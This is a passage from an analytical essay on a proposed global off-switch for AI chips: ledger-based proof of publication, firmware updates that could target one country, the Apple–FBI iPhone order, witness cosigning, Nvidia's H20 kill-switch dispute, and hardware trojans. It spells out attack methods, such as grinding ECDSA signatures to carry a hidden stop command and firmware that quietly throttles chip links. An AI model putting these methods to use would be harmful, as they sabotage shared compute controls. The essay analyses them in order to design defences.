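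A trusted clock would make forgery harder because the chip could require the seven blocks to arrive at roughly the normal rate. Choudhuri and colleagues conclude that a forger would then need most of the network's computing power. Without a clock, a forger with a small share of the world's mining equipment can take longer to produce the blocks. The chip also needs the right difficulty level for the puzzles. If the manufacturer fixed the required difficulty in 2027, better mining equipment would make forgery cheaper every year.

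Outsiders would probably not notice the forgery. The forger never sends the private blocks to the network, so the only public sign might be that the public chain slows slightly if many miners leave to work on them. If somebody leaked the private blocks, anyone could see that they were missing from the public chain, but nobody could tell from the blocks who had made them.

### When the ledger changes its rules

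AI chips may stay in use for many years, and blockchains change during that time. Lion's proposal would break every existing light client that relies on the committee. It is still a draft, and its discussion thread, *EIP-8390* (2026), listed no outside reviews when it opened on 20 August. But smaller changes can also break light clients. According to Ethereum's *Gloas Light Client*, the next upgrade changes the data that light clients receive, and existing ones have to be adapted. EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026) reports that developers plan to activate the upgrade on a test network on 15 December 2026 and have not yet set a date for the main network.

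A chip with an outdated ledger check would reject every new proof, so all the chips would stop even if the signatories published a valid message. A blockchain's developers could thus cause a worldwide shutdown by accident if they changed how the blockchain works.

An abandoned ledger would also be easier to forge. If Ethereum abolished the committee, chips that still used the old rule would keep trusting the last committee they had accepted. Its members would have no further committee work to do, and some might sell or neglect their old keys. Anyone who collected 342 of those keys could continue the old chain privately and choose every later committee.

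The manufacturer could prevent both problems by updating the ledger check in the firmware, but whoever controlled that update could also point some chips to a different ledger. The chips could instead accept messages without a proof if the ledger failed, but the signatories could then release messages in secret by making the ledger appear to have failed. A simple log built for this purpose, with rules that nobody needs to change, might therefore suit the chips better than a busy blockchain, if rivals ran it jointly.

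### Getting the message past a blockade

An enemy who could not withhold the signature from one country might try to stop it at the border. This would be difficult, because the message with three ordinary signatures is only 224 bytes long. It would fit in a printed QR code, or a diplomat could carry it in a notebook as 448 letters and digits. Someone could read those over the telephone in less than ten minutes, and a radio station could broadcast them.

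The formula for leaks now favours the excluded country. If 20 couriers each have only a 20% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. One copy is enough for every data centre in the country, so the blockade would have to stop every copy, every week.

Proof of publication makes the delivery larger. Seven Bitcoin block headers take up 560 bytes, and the transaction and its path to the first header add perhaps another kilobyte. Ethereum's light-client protocol needs more data, because a chip has to receive the public keys of each new committee. At 48 bytes per key, that is about 25 kilobytes every 27 hours, or 150 kilobytes a week. That is too much to read out over the telephone, but it fits on a memory stick.

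Delay would be a more realistic danger than a complete blockade. If a courier took three days, chips might sit idle for three days in the first week. The signatories could avoid this by publishing each message several days before the chips needed it, but each day of advance publication would delay the start of a pause by a day.

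## Firmware updates that change who is authorized

A valid weekly message keeps a chip running only if the chip still has the program that accepts it. In Petrie's 2024 design, the firmware file contains the regulator's public key, and the manufacturer's signature on the file protects that key from tampering by anyone except the manufacturer. Anyone who can sign firmware can replace the key, add a list of serial numbers or delete the check without the three signatories' agreement. Petrie points out that an attacker could do this without stealing the manufacturer's signing key, by bribing an employee to slip the change into an official release.

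The acceptance rule therefore depends on the firmware version, f, and becomes A_f(m, t, d). Two chips that receive the same message can now behave differently because they run different firmware, because they run the same firmware but it uses each chip's own data, d, or because one chip's firmware has expired.

### Targeted, conditional and missing updates

Suppose a manufacturer has sold chips to countries X and Y and wants to disable X's. It could make special firmware for X, but X's owners would have to install it, and a wary government would first compare the file with the one Y received. Exempting Y would work better. The signatories declare a pause, and the manufacturer gives Y firmware that skips the weekly check. Y's owners are glad to install it, so only X's chips stop.

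A conditional update goes to everyone as the same file, so owners cannot detect the targeting by comparing copies. The file contains an instruction such as "from epoch 200, run at a tenth of normal speed if the region code is X". The condition could instead name a chip model that X bought in large numbers. By the time the slowdown begins, owners may have been running the new firmware for months, and rollback protection prevents them from returning to the old version.

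Withholding an update can stop X's chips only if firmware expires. Different chip models usually need different firmware, so the manufacturer might release a dozen files every three months. If it leaves out the file for X's model, X's chips stop when their current version expires, even though they hold a valid weekly message. The manufacturer only has to do nothing, just as the signatories do to impose a pause, so it doesn't need to get anything into X's data centres or deceive anyone there.

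### The order to unlock one iPhone

The United States government once tried to obtain a targeted update through the courts. After attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015, the FBI had an iPhone that one of the attackers had used but did not know its passcode. The phone was set to erase its data after ten wrong attempts. On 16 February 2016, a magistrate judge, Sheri Pym, ordered Apple to help the FBI.

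The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (2016) required Apple to disable the phone's auto-erase function, let the FBI enter passcodes electronically and remove any added delay between attempts. It suggested that Apple supply a signed software file containing the phone's unique identifier, so that the file would run only on that phone.

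The FBI needed Apple because an iPhone starts up only with code that Apple has signed. Perino (2016), in *Declaration of Stacey Perino*, an FBI engineer's statement to the court, explained that Apple's public key is fixed in the phone's read-only memory, where no software can change it. Apple was also already signing every update for one particular phone:

1. The phone sends Apple's server its 64-bit identifier, a nonce and fingerprints of the software it wants to install.
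2. The server signs a package that includes all of these.
3. The phone checks that the identifier and the nonce are its own before it installs the software.

Apple did this to prevent people from copying an old version of the system from one phone to another. The government cited it as reassurance that the FBI's file would not work on other phones, because changing the phone identifier in the file would invalidate Apple's signature.

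For AI chips, this property would remove a safeguard, because a leaked global signature lets everyone run their chips, whereas leaked firmware that Apple's method had tied to one chip would be useless to everyone else. Compliant chips should therefore not copy the method. A version counter, which Petrie's design uses for rollback protection, keeps out old firmware without identifying any device.

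The FBI had the phone and wanted a signature that would remove a restriction on it. A government that wanted to exempt its own AI chips from a pause would be in the same position. It would have the chips in its data centres, and its courts might have jurisdiction over the manufacturer. The case is a weaker precedent for shutting down a rival's chips, because the rival would have to install the update.

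It also left open whether a government can demand such a file. Apple fought the order. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Search of an Apple iPhone*, the government announced on 28 March that it had got into the phone without Apple's help. Pym withdrew the order the next day.

But the government had hinted that it could ask for more. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Another FBI Filing on the San Bernardino iPhone Case*, quotes a footnote in which it said it had not demanded Apple's source code and "private electronic signature" because it thought Apple would like that even less, but offered this as an alternative if Apple preferred. Keeping the signing key in tamper-resistant hardware would not have solved the problem, according to Princeton CITP's *Apple, FBI, and Software Transparency*, a blog post by an inventor of a defence described below, because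 the government could order Apple to sign the file and keep the order secret. The post adds that the publicity was unusual, since the FBI could have had the order sealed. A chip manufacturer might receive a secret order, and the public might not learn of it until a pause was over.

### A check that no update can reach

The most direct defence is to build the check into the circuit. Petrie's 2025 design wires the authorizer's public keys into the chip during manufacture. If the manufacturer instead wrote them into one-time memory afterwards, somebody could give some chips the wrong keys, by accident or on purpose. If the rest of the check is also in the circuit, no firmware update can change it, even a signed one.

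Nobody can repair it either. As described earlier, a message with the epoch number one million could make a chip refuse all later messages. If the designers missed that flaw, it would stay in every chip they had sold. A break in the signature method would also be permanent, unless the chip had backup circuits that used different cryptography.

Lost keys are another danger. Under Buterin's rule a chip needs all three signatures, so losing one private key would permanently stop every compliant chip. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several parts of the world, which makes loss less likely but creates more copies that could be stolen or seized.

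The designers could also set a fixed procedure for replacing keys. If a chip accepts a signatory's new key only when all three current keys have signed it, a signatory can hand over to a successor, but the procedure doesn't help if a key is lost or a signatory refuses to leave. If two signatures are enough, the other two signatories can replace a lost key. They can also expel a signatory that is refusing to end a pause.

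A waiting period would slow such an expulsion, but a chip without a trusted clock can measure time only by the messages it receives. If a new key took effect after 26 more weekly messages, the waiting period would never end during a pause, because no messages arrive. The two bodies could not end the pause this way, but they also could not recover from a lost key, because nobody can produce the 26 messages without that key.

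Replacing keys also creates a new way to target particular chips. If the signatories sign two different replacements and send one to X's chips and the other to Y's, the two groups will need different weekly signatures from then on, as if the factory had given them separate batch keys. Each replacement would need the same proof of publication as a weekly message, but the signatories could still split the chips by publishing both versions. Threshold signing, described earlier, avoids the problem because the public key never changes.

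### Updates that every signatory must approve

If the check stays in the firmware, the chip can require signatures besides the manufacturer's. Petrie and Aarne (2025) give a short program for this in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a companion to their report on international security. The chip computes a fingerprint of the new firmware, then checks the attached signatures, ignoring those from unknown signers and repeat signatures from the same signer. It installs the firmware once it has counted k valid signatures.

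Because the list of signers and the number k are part of the firmware, an approved update can change both. Petrie and Aarne intend this, so that the parties can adapt the procedure. But the approval rule then protects a country only until an update removes it from the list. They also suggest that minor changes, such as changing a setting within an agreed range, could need fewer signatures than a full update. That would save time, but changing a chip's maximum speed could do a great deal of harm even within the agreed range.

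If every approver has to sign, as in Aarne and Petrie's design, no approver can get a secret exemption from the manufacturer alone, and the others cannot pass a rule against an approver without its consent. But this makes updates slower, because a new restriction has to wait until the approver least worried about the danger agrees, and an urgent repair could wait just as long.

Requiring unanimity does not protect countries outside the group of approvers. If the approvers are A, B and C, they can all sign an update that slows down D's chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could share one seat as a collective approver, but this would protect D only if the other small states were willing to veto such an update.

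With majority voting, even a member could become the target. Aarne and Petrie warn that members with a controlling share of the votes could pass rules that throttle a type of chip or AI model used mainly by one state. The majority might do this because of a political quarrel or to force the leading AI developer to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie add that some people could see this as an advantage, because it would limit the power of a state that was pulling ahead.

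### Making every update public

An approver can show a signature to prove that it signed an update, but proving that it signed no others is much harder. Petrie and Aarne think this would probably take hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds a copy of the approver's private key. Another approach is to make chips refuse any update that has not been made public.

Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015) proposed such a method in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, noting the danger that governments might coerce vendors to send compromised updates to particular users. Before an authority releases a signed statement, it sends the statement to a large group of independent witnesses, who record it, make whatever checks they can and add their own signatures. The receiving device accepts the statement only if enough of them, for example half, have signed.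 The rule can also take account of groups of witnesses, so AI chips could require signatures from half of the witnesses in each rival bloc.

The proof arrives with the update, so the device needs no internet connection for this check. That matters when someone else controls the connection. According to the Princeton post, a device can detect some kinds of secret update only by comparing information with servers elsewhere, and the FBI could have prevented that comparison by keeping the phone offline. Ordinary logs also involve few parties. Syta and colleagues write that an attacker can get a false website certificate past Certificate Transparency with signatures from one certificate authority and two log servers.

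Thousands of signatures would be unwieldy, so their system, CoSi, combines them into one, typically less than 100 bytes long. In tests with simulated long-distance delays, 8,000 witnesses signed a statement in about two seconds, whereas collecting signatures individually became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses. Speed would hardly matter for chip firmware, which changes a few times a year, but a large group of witnesses would be much harder to bribe or threaten.

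Witnesses can notice that a manufacturer has signed two different files as version 12. If the manufacturer calls the second file version 12.1, they can see that it signed a version most customers never received, but they generally cannot tell what the file does. The transparency.dev blog post *can i get a witness network* makes the same point about firmware logs in use today. Witnesses make sure that everyone sees the same log, while separate monitors have to judge whether the logged firmware is legitimate.

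Software companies now use such logs on a large scale. Google announced in 2026 that each of its production Android apps released after 1 May would have an entry in a public ledger. Google calls a signature a "certificate of origin" and the ledger entry a "certificate of intent", because a thief or a disloyal employee can also produce a validly signed app. Help Net Security's *Google expands Android Binary Transparency to counter supply chain attacks* explains that if a newer Google-signed app is missing from the ledger, Google did not release it as production software. The ledger adds to one that has covered the system software of Google's Pixel phones since 2023. *Binaries Under Doormats*, a post by davek, one of the people behind the announcement, presents the independently witnessed log as a way to defeat covert updates, since any change leaves permanent evidence.

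Evidence helps only if somebody checks it. According to *Named policies for Sigsum* (Rudberg, 2026), software that verifies signatures using Sigsum, a free logging system, rejects any signature that isn't in the public log, and monitors can raise an alert when an unexpected one appears. AI chips would also need to reject signatures that aren't in a public log.

A firmware log would also need to record more than today's logs usually do. Sigsum logs signed checksums, and the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda describes a similar log for the programming language Go, which stores the name, version and hash of each software module. As with the weekly message, a hash would not be enough. If the log had to contain the whole file, every owner could install any firmware that skipped the weekly check, so that firmware would no longer favour anyone.

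The manufacturer can get around this by writing the condition into the file. For example, the firmware could skip the check only on 5,000 listed chips, which would not help anyone else who downloaded it. The witnesses would expose the update, and other governments could protest, but the 5,000 chips would still run. Witnesses could stop such an update only by refusing to sign it. Syta and colleagues allow for refusals when a statement breaks a known policy. But witnesses with that power could also block a security fix, and if firmware expired, they could shut down every chip by refusing long enough.

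### Finding the condition and judging it

Somebody has to read the program to find a hidden condition, but manufacturers usually publish firmware as machine code, which is hard to interpret. With a reproducible build, the manufacturer publishes the source code and the exact tools it used, and anyone who repeats the process gets an identical file. Experts in rival countries can then read the source, compile it and confirm that it produces the file the chips will install. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, an earlier report on their design, that owners could compile their updates themselves.

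The burden would fall mainly on manufacturers, which would have to reveal code they now treat as a trade secret. Attackers could study the code too. The method would also miss some conditions. According to the Princeton post, backdoors can be hard to spot even in source code, and both accidental and deliberate flaws can go unnoticed for years. The firmware could also read an innocent-looking settings file that arrives later, so the chips would have to treat settings as strictly as code.

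Even a condition in plain view can be hard to judge. Consider this line:

```
if board_revision == 7:  link_speed = SLOW
```

A line of firmware that throttles chips on one version of the circuit board might be a genuine fix for a faulty connector, but it would also throttle country X's chips if most boards of that version had gone there. Firmware has many such lines because it has to deal with different memory suppliers, cooling systems and known defects. Unlike the weekly check, which can ignore all of the chip's data d, a program that manages the hardware has to use some of it.

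It would be safer if chips automatically rejected discriminatory updates, whoever signed them. Aarne and Petrie discuss such "rules about future rules" and find them hard to build. They see no clear way to state with technical precision the principle that future rules should not favour or harm particular states. Almost any rule affects some states more than others. For instance, a limit on very large groups of chips burdens the country that has the most of them, even if the rule names no country. A ban on reading the serial number would be easy to enforce but would not catch the line about board revision 7.

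Petrie and Aarne add that any firm promise about future updates needs a part of the program that no update can modify. A commitment not to target anyone therefore has the same drawback as a check fixed in the circuit, because nobody can correct it later.

### Owners who may say no

Owners could instead protect themselves by refusing suspicious updates. If firmware never expires, a country that distrusts version 12 can stay on version 11, and a missing update does it no immediate harm. As Aarne and Petrie explain, owners who are free to choose will install an update only if it leaves them better off overall, so restrictions on chips already in use can be loosened but not tightened against their owners' wishes.

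The drawback is that nobody can force a repair either. If the first version has a flaw that lets chips run without the weekly message, the owners who most want to evade a pause will keep that version. Aarne and Petrie also point out that the parties could not tighten the rules after learning of a new danger. They can imagine governments starting with very strict chips after a serious AI incident, then permitting more kinds of work as they learned what was safe.

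The ratchet has a further weakness for a global signature, because it blocks selective restrictions but allows selective exemptions. Looser rules preserve neutrality only if they are looser for every chip. Suppose an update lets one chip model run without the weekly message. The update satisfies the ratchet because it tightens nobody's rules, and the owners of that model will install it at once. When the signatories next declare a pause, their chips will keep running while everyone else's stop.

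### Expiry as a second authorization

Aarne and Petrie's expiring firmware works the opposite way. Each version specifies its lifetime, a clock on the device tracks it, and owners have to install a newer version before it expires. The first versions might last only a month so that the approvers could fix mistakes quickly.

A compliant chip with this feature would need two permissions. It would run only if

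A(m, t) × B(u, t, d) = 1

where A is the weekly check and B equals 1 if the chip has an unexpired firmware version u. The first factor can be perfectly neutral. If B is 0 for X's chips and 1 for Y's, X's chips stop and Y's keep running. With a three-month lifetime, the people who sign firmware would have 20 opportunities to bring this about over five years.

The premises of the global signature would therefore have to hold for firmware too. Every chip would have to accept the same update, whoever owned it, and every owner would have to be able to get it. This is difficult because different models need different firmware. The manufacturer could sign one bundle containing the firmware for every model, which would at least make an omission visible. But the bundle might include a version for X's model that installed correctly and then failed, and a chip of another model could not detect that.

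Petrie and Aarne describe another way to force updates, in which each licence states the lowest firmware version that a chip may use. A global message could also state a minimum version. Suppose message 149 requires version 12, and the manufacturer has given version 12 to everyone except X. All the chips receive the same message and compare the required version with their own, and only X's chips stop. The version number is part of d, so the rule is no longer non-discriminating.

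Expiry also lets any approver stop the chips by refusing to sign the next update, unless some of the approvers can extend the current version without the rest, which carries the risk of secret extensions described earlier. Aarne and Petrie describe a worse case, in which a state that had found a way to bypass the lock on its own chips refuses to sign any more updates. Everybody else's chips would then stop while its own kept running.

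Their remedy for some of these problems is a baseline, a restricted mode that nobody can revoke. A chip returns to it when its firmware expires. Aarne and Petrie compare the baseline to a bill of rights, since it would always allow small computations. The level is hard to choose. They note that a generous baseline would leave little for the rules to control, and a very strict one would be almost as bad as none. Security flaws in the baseline would also be permanent unless owners agreed to fix them. With a baseline, a missing update would no longer stop X's chips completely, but if the baseline were a tenth of normal performance, X would still lose 90% of its computing power while Y lost nothing.

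### A neutral check inside a chip that firmware controls

The best of these defences might seem to be a combination that puts the weekly check in the circuit, where nobody can change it, and leaves everything else to replaceable firmware. No update could then alter the keys, the epoch counter or the allowance. If the check also controlled operations essential to the chip, as in Petrie's off-switch, firmware could not let the chip run without the signatories' message.

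But firmware could still stop the chip from running well. Suppose that the manufacturer's government orders it to slow down X's chips, and that the firmware can recognize them by model or serial number. The following functions would all be available:

| Function left to firmware | Ordinary purpose | Possible use against X |
|---|---|---|
| Power and clock speed | Prevents overheating | Limits the chip to a tenth of its speed |
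| Links between chips | Chooses a rate the cables can carry | Lowers the rate so that large groups work badly |
| Memory | Switches off faulty areas | Marks good memory as faulty |
| Fault handling | Halts a chip that makes errors | Reports errors that did not happen |
| Message delivery | Passes the weekly message to the check | Discards the message |

Petrie and colleagues list two of these, restricting power and blocking communication, as ways for their own system to enforce rules. The fixed check would not detect a cut in clock speed. A chip running at a tenth of its normal speed would still have 90% of its weekly allowance left at the end of the week. Although the signatories would have fully authorized the chips, a country with 100,000 of them would have only the computing power of 10,000 running at normal speed.

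Slower links would be harder to recognize as sabotage. Suppose a group of chips training a model repeatedly computes for 1 second, then exchanges results for 0.2 seconds. If the firmware makes the links 20 times slower, the exchange takes 4 seconds and each round takes 5 seconds instead of 1.2. Training falls to 24% of its former speed, although each chip passes every test when examined alone. A user with a single chip would notice nothing, so the slowdown would mainly affect the large projects that governments care about most.

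Discarding the weekly message would stop the chip completely. In Petrie's off-switch, an ordinary controller on the chip could carry licences to the checking circuits. He treats everything outside those circuits as untrusted. This prevents forgery because a corrupt controller cannot make a false licence valid, but the controller can still fail to deliver a genuine one. A neutral chip would need a separate input that lets the owner send the message directly to the checking circuits.

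The combined design therefore achieves only one of the scheme's two aims. No update could exempt a favoured country from a pause, assuming the firmware could not disturb the fixed circuits, for example by manipulating their voltage. But an update could still single out a country for a slowdown at any other time.

The combination makes it less risky to let owners refuse updates. The main argument for forced updates was that an old flaw might let chips escape the weekly check. With the check in the circuit, a firmware flaw should not allow that, so the firmware has less need to expire. X could then keep a version that its own experts had read and compiled, and try each new one on a few chips first. While it stayed on the old version, X would miss some repairs and improvements, but the manufacturer could no longer slow X's chips without X's cooperation.

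## Checking chips for hidden selective switches

A country that compiles its own firmware still depends on circuits that someone else designed and made. A chip could follow the published acceptance rule for years and still contain a hidden circuit that stops it on a secret command. In 2025, China's internet regulator publicly raised this fear about a chip that was not supposed to have an off-switch.

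### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

Nvidia made the H20 specifically for Chinese data centres, to comply with US export controls, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company over suspected backdoors, which are hidden ways to enter or control a device. The regulator's statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, gave two grounds for suspicion: US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and American AI experts had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were already mature. Neither involved anything found in an H20. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator also told Nvidia to submit documents.

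Nvidia published its denial on 5 August, according to *Nvidia Denies Chinese Allegations of ‘Kill Switches’ in AI Chips* (Sun, 2025). In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He was also answering American policymakers who wanted such switches. He argued that a hard-wired switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers could exploit, and compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. He did not object to optional software that the user controls, such as the remote wipe on a phone.

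Reber's example was the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993 with built-in access for itself. Each chip had its own key, and two agencies were each to hold half of it. Researchers found flaws, and Reber writes that the backdoor alone undermined users' confidence. The best-known flaw, which the cryptographer Matt Blaze described in 1994, let users evade the government's access but did not give outsiders access. A global signature would need no secret key in the chip, so part of the comparison fails. Reber's objection to single points of failure still applies, because a thief with the signatories' keys could undo a pause everywhere.

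The denial did not satisfy Beijing. According to Advisor Perspectives (2025), officials wrote to Chinese companies asking, among other things, whether they had found security problems in Nvidia's hardware. Kumar reports in *Nvidia's H20 chips under fire in China* that the notices urged companies to avoid the H20 in national security projects. The National (2025) cites media reports that China then blocked imports of the chip because of the investigation.

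When the United States decided to allow sales of the more powerful H200, the trade scholar Tu Xinquan told China Daily that the security concerns were "not baseless" and that some institutions would buy while others stayed cautious. The Decoder (2026) reported in January that Beijing was expected to allow commercial purchases but bar the chips from the military, government agencies, state-owned enterprises and critical infrastructure. The government apparently could not rule out a hidden switch, so it planned to limit the damage one could do.

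Later events partly supported the regulator's claim about tracking. According to Bill Foster in Newsroom America, Nvidia privately called the checks in the Chip Security Act feasible. In November 2026 the company announced that it would require foreign neoclouds to use its free Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Fifteen months earlier, Reber had defended such software by arguing that customers chose it. Neither event is evidence of a remote shutdown function, and nobody has publicly shown one in an H20.

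American law offers limited reassurance. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the Chip Security Act as first proposed would have had officials assess whether chips needed further mechanisms, possibly including a kill switch. Supporters reply in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. But Huizenga's amendment states only that nothing in the section directs the Secretary of Commerce to require one, and it leaves the Secretary's powers under other laws untouched. A manufacturer that added a switch voluntarily would not violate the amendment.

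### A secret command inside a public message

A hardware trojan is a deliberate, hidden change to a circuit. If T is the secret trigger and x is everything the chip receives, a compliant chip with a trojan follows this rule:

runs = A(m, t) × (1 − T(x, d))

T equals 0 for almost every input, so the chip passes ordinary tests. When a chip with the right data d receives the right command, T becomes 1 and the chip stops, even though it holds a valid message.

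The command could arrive inside the weekly message. In the 1980s, the mathematician Gustavus Simmons described this way of hiding information and called it a subliminal channel. In his example, two prisoners may exchange signed letters only if the warden can read them, so they hide their escape plan in the digits of the signatures. Simmons had met the problem while studying arms-control equipment that each superpower would place on the other's territory to count missiles. Ten hidden bits in a sensor's report would have been enough to identify one silo among a thousand.

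With a global signature, the hidden bits would travel towards the inspected country. Suppose the chips check three separate ECDSA signatures. A signatory can make many valid ECDSA signatures on one message by changing the random number it uses. A hidden circuit could compute a 32-bit fingerprint from the signature, the chip's model number and a secret key, and stop the chip if all 32 bits are zero. To stop country X's chip model, one signatory that knew the secret key would keep signing the same message until it found a signature that gave an all-zero fingerprint for that model. This would take about 4.3 billion (2³²) attempts on average, or about 12 hours at 100,000 attempts a second. The signatory would then publish that signature as usual.

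Everyone would see a valid signature on the agreed text. Over 260 weekly messages, the chance that any honest message would set off the trojan by accident is about 1 in 17 million. Some signing software derives the "random" number from the message, so the same message should always get the same signature, but a chip checking the signature cannot verify that the signer followed that procedure.

Unique signatures, such as those of BLS, close this channel because the signatories have nothing to choose. The format must leave them no choice either, so it can't allow a free comment field, an adjustable expiry time, skipped epoch numbers or two ways of writing the same signature. If an unpredictable epoch value comes from a ledger, whoever writes the ledger entry can try many versions until the entry's hash contains the command. Proof of publication leaves even more room for a command, since it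 may run to many kilobytes that other people helped to write.

A strict format only keeps hidden commands out of the message itself. A data centre also feeds its chips training text, photographs and network traffic, and a trojan could look for its command in any of these. It might not even need a command, because it could use the epoch number to tell the date. A chip could leave the factory with an instruction to stop in epoch 200 if it belongs to a certain model, although the attacker would have to choose the victim and the date years in advance.

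The message still deserves the most care, because it is the one input an owner cannot refuse. Even if an owner isolates a military data centre from every outside network, somebody has to carry in the new signature each week.

### Open designs and formal proofs

To rule out such a circuit, a buyer would first need to see the design. Aarne and Petrie doubt that existing commercial security designs would be good enough for rival states. Manufacturers build them for lower stakes, rush to release chips before competitors, and mix the security functions with other proprietary systems. Buyers usually lack the skill to judge the designs.

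Aarne and Petrie see more promise in open projects such as OpenTitan, a design for a security chip, and Caliptra, a design for a security block inside a larger chip. Anyone can read these designs, and governments could pay for far more reviewers than the projects have now.

But reading a design does not always reveal its purpose. Aarne and Petrie mention two American encryption standards that people suspected the National Security Agency (NSA) of weakening. In the 1970s, the agency influenced unexplained tables of numbers in the cipher DES. Cryptographers later learned that the tables made DES stronger against an attack that was then secret, although its short key was a weakness. The random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG also contained unexplained numbers. Researchers showed in 2007 that whoever chose them could have kept secret information that would let them predict the generator's output,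 and the US standards agency withdrew its support in 2014. Both designs were fully public, but outsiders lacked a convincing reason for each number.

In Aarne and Petrie's proposal, countries that do not trust each other would develop the parts together and justify every design choice to one another, so a designer would have trouble defending a choice made for an ulterior motive. A jointly designed check on the global signature could be small, because it only has to handle a fixed message, a few public keys and a counter.

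Engineers could also prove mathematically that this check treats chips alike. Software would prove that two copies of the circuit give the same answer for every possible input when they receive the same message in the same epoch but have different data d and d′. The stored epoch number would need separate treatment, since it can legitimately differ between chips. Testing cannot replace the proof, because a trojan could be triggered by a single 64-bit value, and trying every value at a billion a second would take up to 585 years.

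But the proof covers only the circuit the engineers gave the software. A power controller elsewhere on the chip can also stop the chip. To prove that nothing else on an H100 responds to a secret command, the engineers would need the full design of a chip with 80 billion transistors and a precise definition of all its normal reasons for slowing down.

Petrie and Aarne's design goals include having no control backdoors and letting third parties verify the system. They warn that spreading security hardware throughout a chip makes the hardware harder to disable but also harder for outsiders to audit, and suggest putting it in a separate block whose design everyone can read. That suggestion conflicts with Petrie's off-switch, which resists attack because thousands of its blocks are scattered among the chip's other circuits. He also suggests using several layouts and several kinds of block, but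 each variation that makes an attack harder also gives inspectors another circuit to check.

### Parts from rival blocs

If joint design fails, Aarne and Petrie suggest duplicating the security processor. Each bloc would design and manufacture one version from the same specification, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A country outside both blocs could trust the pair as long as the blocs did not collude. They suggest the second processor might raise the cost of security from 5% to 10%, which they do not consider fatal.

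They write that each part would block the backdoors in its counterpart. For an off-switch, this is only half true. If a mismatch locks the chip, a corrupt part cannot make it run during a pause, but can stop it at any time by giving the wrong answer. If one approval is enough, the corrupt part has the opposite power. Three parts that decide by majority would prevent both:

| How the chip decides | Can one corrupt part run it during a pause? | Can one corrupt part stop it? |
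|---|---|---|
| Both parts must approve | No | Yes |
| Either part may approve | Yes | No |
| Two of three parts must approve | No | No |

Majority voting needs a third bloc that the other two do not control, and a trusted circuit to count the votes. Aarne and Petrie note that the circuit that compares the two processors similarly needs a mutually trusted enclosure around it. They suggest nesting several enclosures, each made by a different bloc.

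They also consider letting each bloc build the protection for the other's chips, since each would want a product that its rival could not defeat. This might work for the enclosure, but they warn against it for the processor that checks licences, because bloc A could build in a flaw and use it to restrict bloc B's chips. A country that imports complete AI chips is already in bloc B's position, because the supplier would design the check as well as the rest of the chip.

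### Taking chips apart

Even a perfect design gives no assurance about what the factory made. Petrie therefore recommends auditing the final design, then taking apart and imaging a random sample of the manufactured chips. If a share p of the chips contains an alteration that the images always reveal, the chance that n random samples include at least one altered chip is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of chips are altered, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one altered chip. If 0.1% are altered, the same chance requires a sample of about 3,000. But an attacker trying to shut down a country's AI computing would have to alter a large share of its chips. If half were altered, a sample of five would have a 97% chance of including at least one.

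Those samples must come from the country's own deliveries. Suppose a manufacturer sells a million chips, and all 1,000 that go to country X contain a trojan. A worldwide sample of 300 would include at least one of them only 26% of the time, but X would find the trojan in the first chip it examined. X should also choose the samples itself, after delivery, and include spare parts. This matters in practice because Huizenga's amendment would allow security mechanisms to vary by region and buyer.

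To find out whether Y had secretly exempted itself from a pause, X would need to sample chips from Y's data centres, including military ones, and Y would have to let X destroy them. Sampling X's own chips would not reveal an exemption for Y.

The calculation also assumes that an inspector always recognizes an altered chip. If images reveal the alteration only one time in ten, inspecting 300 chips from a batch with 1% altered chips has a 26% chance of detecting one, instead of 95%. If images never reveal it, inspecting more chips doesn't help.

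Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023) tested such inspections in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*. One team made small changes to the design files of four chips, so that the files no longer matched the manufactured circuits. The other team looked for the differences by comparing the files with electron microscope images of the circuits. It found 37 of 40, and all three it missed were on the 28-nanometre chip, which had the smallest features. Current AI chips have much finer features and far more circuits to compare. The inspectors would also need the manufacturer's layout, which is one of its most valuable secrets. Without it, they could compare chips with one another, but they would miss a trojan that every chip contained.

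Some alterations leave a chip's wiring unchanged. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013), Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues weakened a random number generator by changing only the chemical impurities that determine how its transistors behave. The generator still passed its tests. A year later, Sugawara and colleagues showed that an electron microscope could reveal such changes after extra preparation of the chip. Inspectors can therefore detect these changes, but they have to look for them with a suitable method.

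### A known switch in every chip

A global signature would make one part of the inspection easier, because any connection between a chip's identity and its off-switch would break the published rule, whatever its purpose. With device-specific licences, such a connection is normal, and inspectors would have to judge whether the authority might abuse it. Checking a global signature also requires no random number generator, a component that Petrie describes as difficult to verify and that Becker and colleagues managed to sabotage.

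However, the scheme would also make a hidden switch easier to add. Such a switch needs a way to receive a command, a trigger that recognizes the command and a means of stopping the chip. Every compliant chip would already have a circuit that can stop it, and every owner would deliver a new message to that circuit each week. A saboteur would only have to add the trigger. If the hidden switch stopped a chip, the manufacturer could blame a damaged counter or a message that had not loaded properly.

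Nvidia could also no longer assure buyers that its chips have no kill switch. It would have to convince them that the known switch was the only one and that it could only shut down everyone's chips at once. China did not accept even the simpler claim in 2025.

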